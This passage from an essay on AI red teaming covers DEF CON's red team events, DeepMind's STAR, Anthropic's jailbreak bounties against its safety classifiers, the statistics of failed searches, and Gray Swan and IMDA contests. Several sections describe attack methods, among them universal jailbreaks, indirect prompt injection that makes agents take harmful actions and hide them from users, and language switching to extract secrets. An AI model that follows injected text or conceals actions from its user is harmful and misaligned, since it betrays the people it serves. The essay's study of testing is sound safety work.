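Selection between testers is harder to notice. If 500 people each ran this test on a card whose figure was correct, the chance that at least one of them would see eight or more failures is about 40%. That person's incorrect report would be the most impressive at the event. Recording every test partly solves this, because judges can then see how many people tried and found nothing. The systems at DEF CON logged every prompt and answer, and judges who made spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

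A correct average can also hide worse results for a particular group. According to OLMo's card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Shea-Blymyer asked whether the card would need changing if the model refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged testers to look for groups with worse results, including groups that existing tests might not cover at all, such as the Māori. This is good advice, but a tester who checks a hundred groups will find some that look bad by chance, so a suspicious result needs a second test on new prompts.

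### Cattell's verdict

In February 2025 DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers on the 2024 conference. Its chapter on the red teaming event is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village and had organised both Generative Red Teams, wrote in the report that "Public red teaming an AI model is not possible". He argued that this is because developers have not properly documented what their models are supposed to do, and the evaluations in the documentation are inadequate.

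Cattell largely supported public testing, which he had done more than anyone to organise, though the sentence sounds like a rejection of it when read alone. He agreed with the advocates of public exposure that any small team will overlook something, and thought that even the largest companies cannot afford tests for every use of a model. Makers of ordinary software deal with such "unknown unknowns" through bug bounties and disclosure programmes, and Cattell wanted the same for AI. He also thought participants had written better tests for some security topics than the existing ones. But developers would first have to state their intended uses and restrictions, and each report would have to be "a narrative with statistical proof" that a safeguard is too easy to break. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* reported that the organisers had in mind something like the Common Vulnerabilities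 and Exposures system, the software industry's shared catalogue of known flaws.

Cattell objected to asking the public to attack a model without telling them what would count as a failure. He seems to be right, at least about flaws that depend on a model's purpose. People can recognize a smaller class of failures without a model card. For example, giving a stranger working instructions for a weapon would be unacceptable whatever the chatbot's documentation said.

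*Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of its next event, says that the 2023 contest had not uncovered unknown flaws, whereas the freer format of 2024 had. But in 2024 the organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's model card were accurate, and they later found that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. For the third event they offered bounties to people who could show that the evaluations were incomplete or wrong. Measurement improves on anecdote only if the test measures the right thing, a point Chouldechova and colleagues also make about attack success rates.

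Proper reports also take a lot of time and expertise to judge. McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. Some of the 200 reports required knowledge of law or chemistry, and the panel was lucky to have people with that expertise nearby. CSET (2024) called the event's focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction, but noted that the judges had worked nonstop all weekend. CSET added that software can repeat a prompt hundreds of times to establish a failure rate, but cannot determine which failures are worth looking for.

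### Giving testers their targets

At DEF CON the structure lay mostly in what a report had to prove. Google DeepMind's method, STAR, brings it in earlier, by telling each tester what to attack. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had a program write the instructions for every conversation by combining up to five settings:

- the rule that the tester should get the model to break
- how aggressively to try
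- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the race or gender of the people to target, or both

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model in this way, averaging 16 turns each. Two other people then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a judgement. When an attack targeted a particular group, the raters usually belonged to that group. This made a difference for hate speech, where group members considered the rule broken in 50% of cases and other people in 41%. The gap for stereotypes was small enough to be due to chance.

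The program chose the target groups at random, so the results are useful for comparing them. If the testers had picked their own targets, differences between groups might have reflected the testers' choices and skills. The model did not produce significantly more hate or stereotypes about any single race or gender than another, but it did for some combinations of race and gender. For example, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

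Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether specific instructions narrow a search. They compared STAR with Anthropic's crowdworker attacks from 2022, the DEF CON conversations from 2023, and ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to place those on similar subjects close together, and divided the result into 20 topics. The shares in this table come from adding up their counts.

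| Conversations | Three largest topics | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine and wellness | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice; images and software; refusals and AI training | 55% |

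Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than STAR's detailed ones. The counts support this only in the sense that giving people freedom does not guarantee variety. They do not show that STAR covered more, since by this rough measure its conversations were the most concentrated and DEF CON's were the least. STAR's designers did gain control, because the conversations clustered where they had aimed them. DEF CON was also less open-ended than the researchers treat it. One of its set challenges was to extract a credit card number, which helps explain why many participants asked about financial data.

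In the last row of the table, advice and images or software account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of those in the three red-teaming sets combined. Part of the gap arises because STAR's testers could not upload files and because users may flag useless answers as well as harmful ones. Still, none of the three exercises came close to covering what went wrong in ordinary use. The comparison also uses existing collections of conversations with different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

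### How the wording of instructions changes the result

An experiment published in November 2026 isolated that effect, using software instead of human testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using automated attackers. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some gave no definition of harm, and others gave a detailed list of categories with criteria for each.

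The team then took five real sets of instructions, written for people by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had an AI model rewrite them. Each version named one of three harms (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. A broad version might mention only physical harm, an intermediate one loss of life, and a very specific one instructions for making a particular poison. Combining the five originals with each harm and level produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against each of five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total. The researchers removed those in which a model had failed to respond properly, and another AI model judged whether each of the remaining 20,812 had succeeded.

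| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Very specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Across the three harms combined, very broad and very specific targets produced more successful attacks than intermediate ones. The higher success rate for very specific targets came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two harms, the success rate fell as targets became more specific, so the combined result would be a poor guide for most testers.

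Instructions that included a definition of harm had a lower success rate than those without one (15.1% against 18.7%), while those with worked examples had a higher rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may make an AI model more likely to refuse. These two results are weaker than those in the table. The researchers varied the harm and the level of detail themselves, but the definitions and examples came with the five original templates, so any other difference between the templates could explain the results.

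The differences were only a few percentage points, but in the team's statistical model, a typical change in the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Someone who compares two models with differently worded instructions could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in safety. The main patterns held when the team repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, once as the attacker and once as a target.

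No people took part in these attacks, which limits how far the results apply to human red teams. A safety-trained model may start refusing the job when it reads a definition of harm, but a person does not. All the main success figures also depend on the verdicts of one AI judge. A higher success rate does not necessarily make a test more useful. When the instructions for attacking one of the better-guarded targets changed from physical harm in general to a more specific danger, the success rate fell from 13.9% to about 5%. The specific instructions would still be more useful to a tester who wanted to know whether the safeguards held against the worst requests.

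### The objection that a plan finds only what it names

The best evidence against planned testing comes from its supporters. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". STAR's trial used only English and a limited set of rules. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers began requiring submissions in English on the second day because the judges struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. That was sensible for a panel with hundreds of reports to read, but it excluded failures in other languages, which a crowd is unusually good at finding.

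The objection is strongest when someone is trying to get past the safeguards. Attackers aren't bound by the test plan, and if they know what it covers, they can try something else. NIST says security benchmarks have to keep changing because real adversaries constantly look for new attacks and adapt them to particular defences. It recommends competitions between human attackers as one way to keep up. A fixed test also loses value as developers train their models to pass it.

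Supporters of structure can reply that planning how to measure a failure does not require planning where to look for it. The organisers of the 2024 event at DEF CON set the standard of proof in advance but let participants investigate any use of the model. They even ended their list of suggested strategies by asking participants to surprise them. Shea-Blymyer chose to test the model's legal advice, and the rules then required him to show that his first few examples were not flukes.

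Open-ended testing also leaves gaps, as the clusters in the Anthropic and DEF CON conversations show, but testers often keep no record of what they did not try. With a written plan, anyone can see that, for example, nobody tested Korean, and can ask for that test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends that reports name the significant risks that testers knowingly left untested. Such a list cannot include risks that nobody has noticed, and estimating how much a search has missed is a separate problem.

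For those risks, even advocates of structure wanted people to keep searching freely. Feffer's team noted in 2024 that none of the six exercises it reviewed had given a crowd both open instructions and generous resources. Such a crowd would have less reason to repeat the easiest attack, though experts would still have to assess what it found.

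## 2025: bounties on guarded models, and what a failed search shows

In August 2024, according to Techzine, Anthropic opened a bug bounty through HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had far more time and money than the crowds at DEF CON, but Anthropic decided what they would look for and how to score them.

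The attackers targeted a version of Claude guarded by two new safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that training the classifiers started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. An AI model used the list to write sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these. One classifier checked each request, and the other read Claude's answer as it appeared and cut it off if it looked dangerous.

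### The invited bounty

About 800 people applied. An older Claude model graded the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, six of whom it had found in other ways. Of the 405, 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Anthropic gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten. An AI grader compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards, and passed those that scored at least half as high. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers in a report had passed and let them revise the report once.

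The participants worked for two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated that they spent a total of 4,720 hours (with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs calibrated with a survey of 69 participants. People may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the estimate too high.

Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000. No report passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

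One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let Claude continue for up to 128 tokens after the second classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a criminal could still have exploited the error.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that a novice making a weapon needs reliable help with most of a long series of steps. The results partly support Willison's objection. Four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained one to the easiest, so people who pooled their methods could have obtained passing answers to every question. Sharma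 and colleagues combined reports only when they came from the same person. However, they also found that many high-scoring answers were long, vague and of little use to anyone building a weapon.

### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic announced these results and invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, describes eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Entrants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that people could keep working on the same target. It offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

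Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on days six and seven. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The borderline jailbreak required the entrant to supply parts of the final answer. Anthropic paid all four.

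| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level; 13,960 in all |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 by the 339; over 10,000 in all |
| Chats | Not comparable | Over 300,000 by the 339; over 800,000 in all |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One revision per report | Instant grading |
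| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The grader made some mistakes. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also regraded the two people who had stopped one level short.

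### Did the crowd do better?

The selected testers, who searched for two months, and the crowd, which succeeded in a week, attacked different systems, so their results are not directly comparable. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it harder to break but was far too much for a real product. Anthropic had since developed classifiers that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration probably used something close to these.

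The newer classifiers were not necessarily weaker, however. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the bounty's queries against different versions of the system. The prototype let 0.5% of the attacks through, and classifiers built by the newer method let through fewer. But participants had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the test may not show how well the newer classifiers would block attacks designed for them.

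The demonstration was also easier for reasons unrelated to who could enter. A single method had to work on fewer questions, and the questions were more alike. Instant grading let entrants adjust an attack repeatedly, whereas bounty hunters got one correction per report. As Anthropic pointed out, a real attacker has no such grader and would have to test an answer by following it. Entrants could also read the new paper, which described the tactics that had got furthest in the bounty.

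Luck alone might explain the different outcomes. Among the 339 participants Anthropic counted, one entry contained a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 bounty hunters also had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, the probability that all of them would fail was (1 − 1/339)^183, or 58%. The same calculation using hours instead of people, at one success per 3,700 hours, gives about a 28% chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours. A rate based on a single success is very rough, but the two results do not contradict each other. To show that the bounty hunters had missed something, someone would have to try the winning jailbreak on the prototype.

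### What a search without success rules out

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Ten thousand failed attempts therefore suggest a success rate below 3 in 10,000.

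That is little comfort for a product with millions of users. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of revealing it, but 10,000 attempts have only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000). To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, the testers would need to make 300,000 attempts in a row without finding a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. A query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand tries then counts as a warning, even if the first try didn't produce it. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as testers try more queries, and the researchers extend this trend to the number of queries they expect after release.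 Their method could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, though presumably only if the later queries resemble the earlier ones.

Anthropic's later bounties are a good place to apply the 3/n bound. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

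| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Final version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | None |

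The 198,000 attempts on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, which puts the upper bound on its rate at 3 in 198,000, or about 15 per million. The oldest version's observed rate was about 6 per million, which is below that bound, so the result does not show that the final version is harder to break. If it were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would still have produced no universal jailbreak about a third of the time.

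The high-risk jailbreaks are slightly better evidence. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 of them on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also tested the new components on about 7,000 stored exchanges, where a combination of classifiers did better than either alone. That supports the design, but the people who wrote those attacks were not targeting the new system.

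### Estimating what testers have not yet found

The 3/n bound uses only the number of failures. When a search has found something, testers can also learn from how often its discoveries repeat. Testers who keep finding the same five jailbreaks have probably seen most of what their methods can reveal. If nearly every success is of a new kind, they probably have a lot left to find.

Ecologists face this problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their statistical methods to software testing, treating each test input as a caught insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The simplest method is the Good-Turing estimate. If testers have made n attempts and seen f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about f₁/n.

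This is because any of the recorded attempts could have come last, and the last one would have been a discovery only if no other attempt was of the same type. That is true of a share f₁/n of the attempts, so f₁/n is a good guess at how often one more attempt would reveal something new.

In an example with invented numbers, testers make 20,000 attempts on a chatbot, and 200 succeed. They sort the successes into 14 types of jailbreak. Five types account for 188 successes, three types appear twice each, and six appear once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 6/20,000, or 0.03%, so the testers can expect to need about 3,300 more attempts to find one. If the developer completely blocked all 14 known types, about 0.03% of similar attempts would still succeed, compared with 1% before.

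Böhme also borrows a formula that estimates the number of types still missing as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example this comes to 36/6 = 6, so the testers have found 14 of about 20 types.

If no attempt has succeeded, there are no types of success to count, so Böhme counts something more common. He ran an automatic testing program on an image-processing library for a week and never made it crash, but he could record which path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. Any undiscovered crash would be on an undiscovered path, so the chance of a crash could be no higher than that. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to less than 1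 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same kind of upper limit for any search that has exposed no error.

Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of a path through the code, so someone has to decide which jailbreaks count as the same type. In the invented example, treating every wording as a separate type could make all 200 successes unique and raise the estimate from 0.03% to 1%. Sorting the successes into five broad types, each with many examples, would reduce the estimate to zero. A developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can get almost any estimate in between.

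### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas treat attempts as random draws, but people who attack a model learn from its replies. In the demonstration, all four complete passes came in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, the probability of this would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. The levels took time to work through, and the prize may have attracted better attackers from the third day on. Either way, anyone who had applied the 3/n bound on the fifth evening would have been too confident.

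Böhme's testing program learns similarly, by keeping inputs that triggered new behavior and building on them. Ten minutes into one run, he extrapolated that it would have executed 71.7% of the library's code by the fifteenth minute, but it had executed 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were accurate to within a percentage point. Extrapolation therefore often works even though the program learns, but it did not predict this sudden jump.

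When success takes a long series of attempts, it makes more sense to count whole projects than single queries. The one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's second version took 100 hours to develop. People spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, enough for 17 projects of that length. If 17 independent projects all fail, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is about 16%. The 3/n shortcut gives 18% because it is less accurate for small numbers. Describing the same work as 198,000 attempts makes it sound much more reassuring.

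Attempts also resemble one another. The 339 counted participants in the demonstration averaged about 900 chats each, and many of those chats must have been small changes to the same idea. Suppose 10,000 failed attempts consist of 100 variations on each of 100 ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only 100 independent trials, so the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

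Repetition can distort the Good-Turing estimate too. If one person finds an unusual jailbreak and uses it ten times, it no longer counts as a type seen once, even though nobody else has found it. Counting the people who found each type, instead of the attempts that used it, would avoid this.

### New testers bring new methods

The estimates apply only to the kind of tester who did the search, and this problem is harder to correct. Böhme notes the same limit in software testing, where his statistical claims cover only the inputs that the testing program can generate.

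Bounty hunters sent Anthropic's third version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers, which implies an upper bound of about 5 per million queries. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bound may have been accurate for the bounty hunters, but it did not cover people with other skills and equipment.

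Research on ordinary bug bounties suggests that this is common. The programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" has long been used to argue for letting many people inspect software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers typically had about 2.1 times as many bugs. But each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, and the chance of finding another fell quickly.

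Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the particular mix of skills and habits each person brings. Once people have used theirs on a piece of software, they find little more there and do better by moving to another programme. The researchers therefore advise organisers to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping those who have already done well, and warn that invitation-only programmes reduce the pool of participants.

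Programmes with plenty of easy bugs attract more people, which may partly explain the relationship between people and bugs. The data also come from rewards, so they contain little information about those who searched and found nothing. The study found that discoveries declined after a programme's launch. A programme ten times as old could expect about 40% as many a week, partly because researchers left for newer programmes. A quiet bounty may therefore partly reflect fewer people searching.

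Larger rewards can help, though apparently not by attracting more participants. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top rewards for the most serious bugs, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and experienced participants shifted to more valuable bugs. Google raised the rewards for everyone at once, so Wang and colleagues cannot rule out other causes.

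These studies concern ordinary software, where a repaired bug usually stays fixed, so the exact numbers may not apply to jailbreaks. Still, they suggest that after 183 people have spent thousands of hours on a system and failed, a developer would probably learn more by spending the next bounty budget on a few skilled people with different backgrounds than by giving the same group another two months.

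## 2025 and 2026: public contests with fixed targets and scoring

Developers often do not know who has unfamiliar attack skills, and an open contest lets those people come forward. In September and October 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, held a contest in which 631 people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for a share of $40,000. It then launched the Arena, a permanent website for public contests, reasoning that professional red teams are useful but cannot predict what will happen to a model in public use. Anyone can enter, but the organisers choose the targets and fix the scoring in advance, as HackAPrompt's organisers had done with much simpler tasks.

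### The agent challenge of 2025

A far bigger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed money. The targets were agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and email as well as answer questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, one of which entrants had to make it break. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and entrants had to obtain somebody else's records. Entrants attacked some agents by talking to them and others by indirect prompt injection, which means writing text that the agent would come across while it worked.

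The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, including some that had not yet been released. Gray Swan listed most of the models under the names of stars and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. An AI judge ruled on each submission immediately, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to experts at AISI. The rules banned automated tools and required entrants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

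Nearly 2,000 people took part. The results Gray Swan (2025) published for each model total 62,137 successful attacks in 1,797,957 chats, a success rate of 3.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 1.47% when it reasoned before answering, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 6.49%. Yet entrants broke every model in every scenario, which Zou and colleagues report as a success rate of 100%. The 100% means that no scenario withstood a month of determined effort, while the 3.5% also depends on how many poor ideas people tried. In a talk that December, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) gave the rate as one violation every 25 chats, although the published totals give one in 29.

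Zou and colleagues give a third set of figures, with average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall. These must use a different denominator or method of averaging, since the totals give an overall rate of 3.5%. Direct and indirect attacks also used different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding an instruction in a document, although a nearly fivefold gap is hard to attribute to the scenarios alone.

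The ranking of models may also be misleading. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate of successful attacks against it, presumably because entrants had already worked out which attacks were effective. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous after the contest at their developers' request, so the public who tested them was not told which models those results belonged to.

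### Turning successes into a benchmark

The organisers used the attacks to build a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They filtered out doubtful successes with a stricter AI judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination had five that passed the filter.

They ran these attacks on 19 models. One attack per scenario made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had worked before, many of them on the same models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which is more informative because neither model had been in the contest.

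Because attacks can transfer between models, a crowd's discoveries can serve as a systematic test of later models. Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models worked on more of the others, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to swap in a new request, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Bigger or more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o, but entrants beat it slightly more often (2.58% against 2.41%).

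The benchmark is still used to test newer models than the ones it came from. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from ART and from Gray Swan's automated attacker. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports results from an internal test instead, so customers cannot compare the two companies' figures.

### One contest, two success rates

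A later contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which agents used everyday software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Entrants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. They had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the answer.

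| | Agent challenge | Indirect injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Chats | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per chat | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Attacks kept for reuse | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The contests differed in their tasks, models and definitions of success, so agents may have made progress even though the overall rates were similar.

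In the second contest, entrants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues, who call each try a chat, counted 271,588 chats after removing exact duplicates. Entrants submitted 67,634 of these, and the judges accepted 8,648. The attack success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, 3.2%, which is better for a developer who wants to know how often a motivated person's attack works. The 12.8% depends heavily on how well entrants could recognise a success after seeing the reply. If they had been choosier about what they submitted, it would have risen without any change in the models. But the 3.2% is probably a little too low, because nobody judged the other 204,000 chats, and any success that an entrant overlooked or chose not to submit counts as a failure.

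Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. Entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios other than the four warm-ups, and beat Opus in 13 of them. If attacks like these succeed independently 0.5% of the time, an agent that faces 200 of them has a 63% chance of obeying at least one.

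The number of people attacking each model does not seem to explain the ranking. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more did not have clearly higher rates. General ability also explains little of the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but Kimi's rate was 4.8%.

The researchers then ran the 2,679 stored attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the 276 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, almost none worked on Opus. A reusable test should therefore use attacks collected from the most resistant model available, because one built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look perfect. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and transfer may look easier than it is because entrants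 could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Attacks also often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so trying each one once gives only a rough measurement.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published as its own analysis, stresses that entrants beat every model, that the models still differed sharply, and that attacks transferred from resistant models to weaker ones much more than the reverse. It suggests that organisations could use such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent. CAISI helped to design the analysis and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent check. CAISI considers contests particularly useful for testing models that already resist the known attacks in fixed tests.

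### What a more varied group can find

Opening a contest to the whole world does not guarantee varied attempts. Dziemian and colleagues used an AI model to sort the attempts by technique, and it labelled only 1,550, fewer than 1%, as using another language or switching between languages. The prizes did not depend on language, and this technique had one of the lowest success rates.

Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, recruited people for their language skills. In its first challenge, in late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers in English and regional languages. The 2026 challenge focused on leaks of confidential data. According to IMDA, more than 80 people from 14 countries attacked simulated apps in seven tasks, each requiring them to extract a protected phrase. Tasks that fewer people solved earned more points. Prizes went to the three best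 participants in English and to the best from each country in the regional languages, which gave participants a reason to test in every language.

One of these was the app that withstood attacks in English for more than an hour but failed at once in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA suggests that models learn from less text in some languages and may not recognise that two expressions refer to the same secret. This was a single comparison, and IMDA calls its findings initial. It also saw an app protect its data once and reveal it another time in response to the same prompt, so the immediate failure in Khmer may have been partly due to chance. The case still shows that a test in English can make an app look much safer than it is for a Khmer speaker.

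A team of English-speaking experts could have run the same test if someone had included Khmer in the plan and found a person to write the questions. Now that the weakness is known, adding languages to a planned test is straightforward.

NIST's public pilot took a different approach to variety by recruiting from the general public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that anyone aged 18 or over and living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which had also helped organise the 2023 event at DEF CON, ran the pilot online in September and October 2024 and invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Participants attacked three models in three everyday roles. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, false information or nonsensical itineraries from a travel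 adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television. Security specialists might never think of a spoiler as a failure, and people with a food allergy may know better than specialists what to ask a meal planner.

The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers in the open round for a closed, in-person exercise at a security conference that October. The team attacked office software from four developers and assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers.

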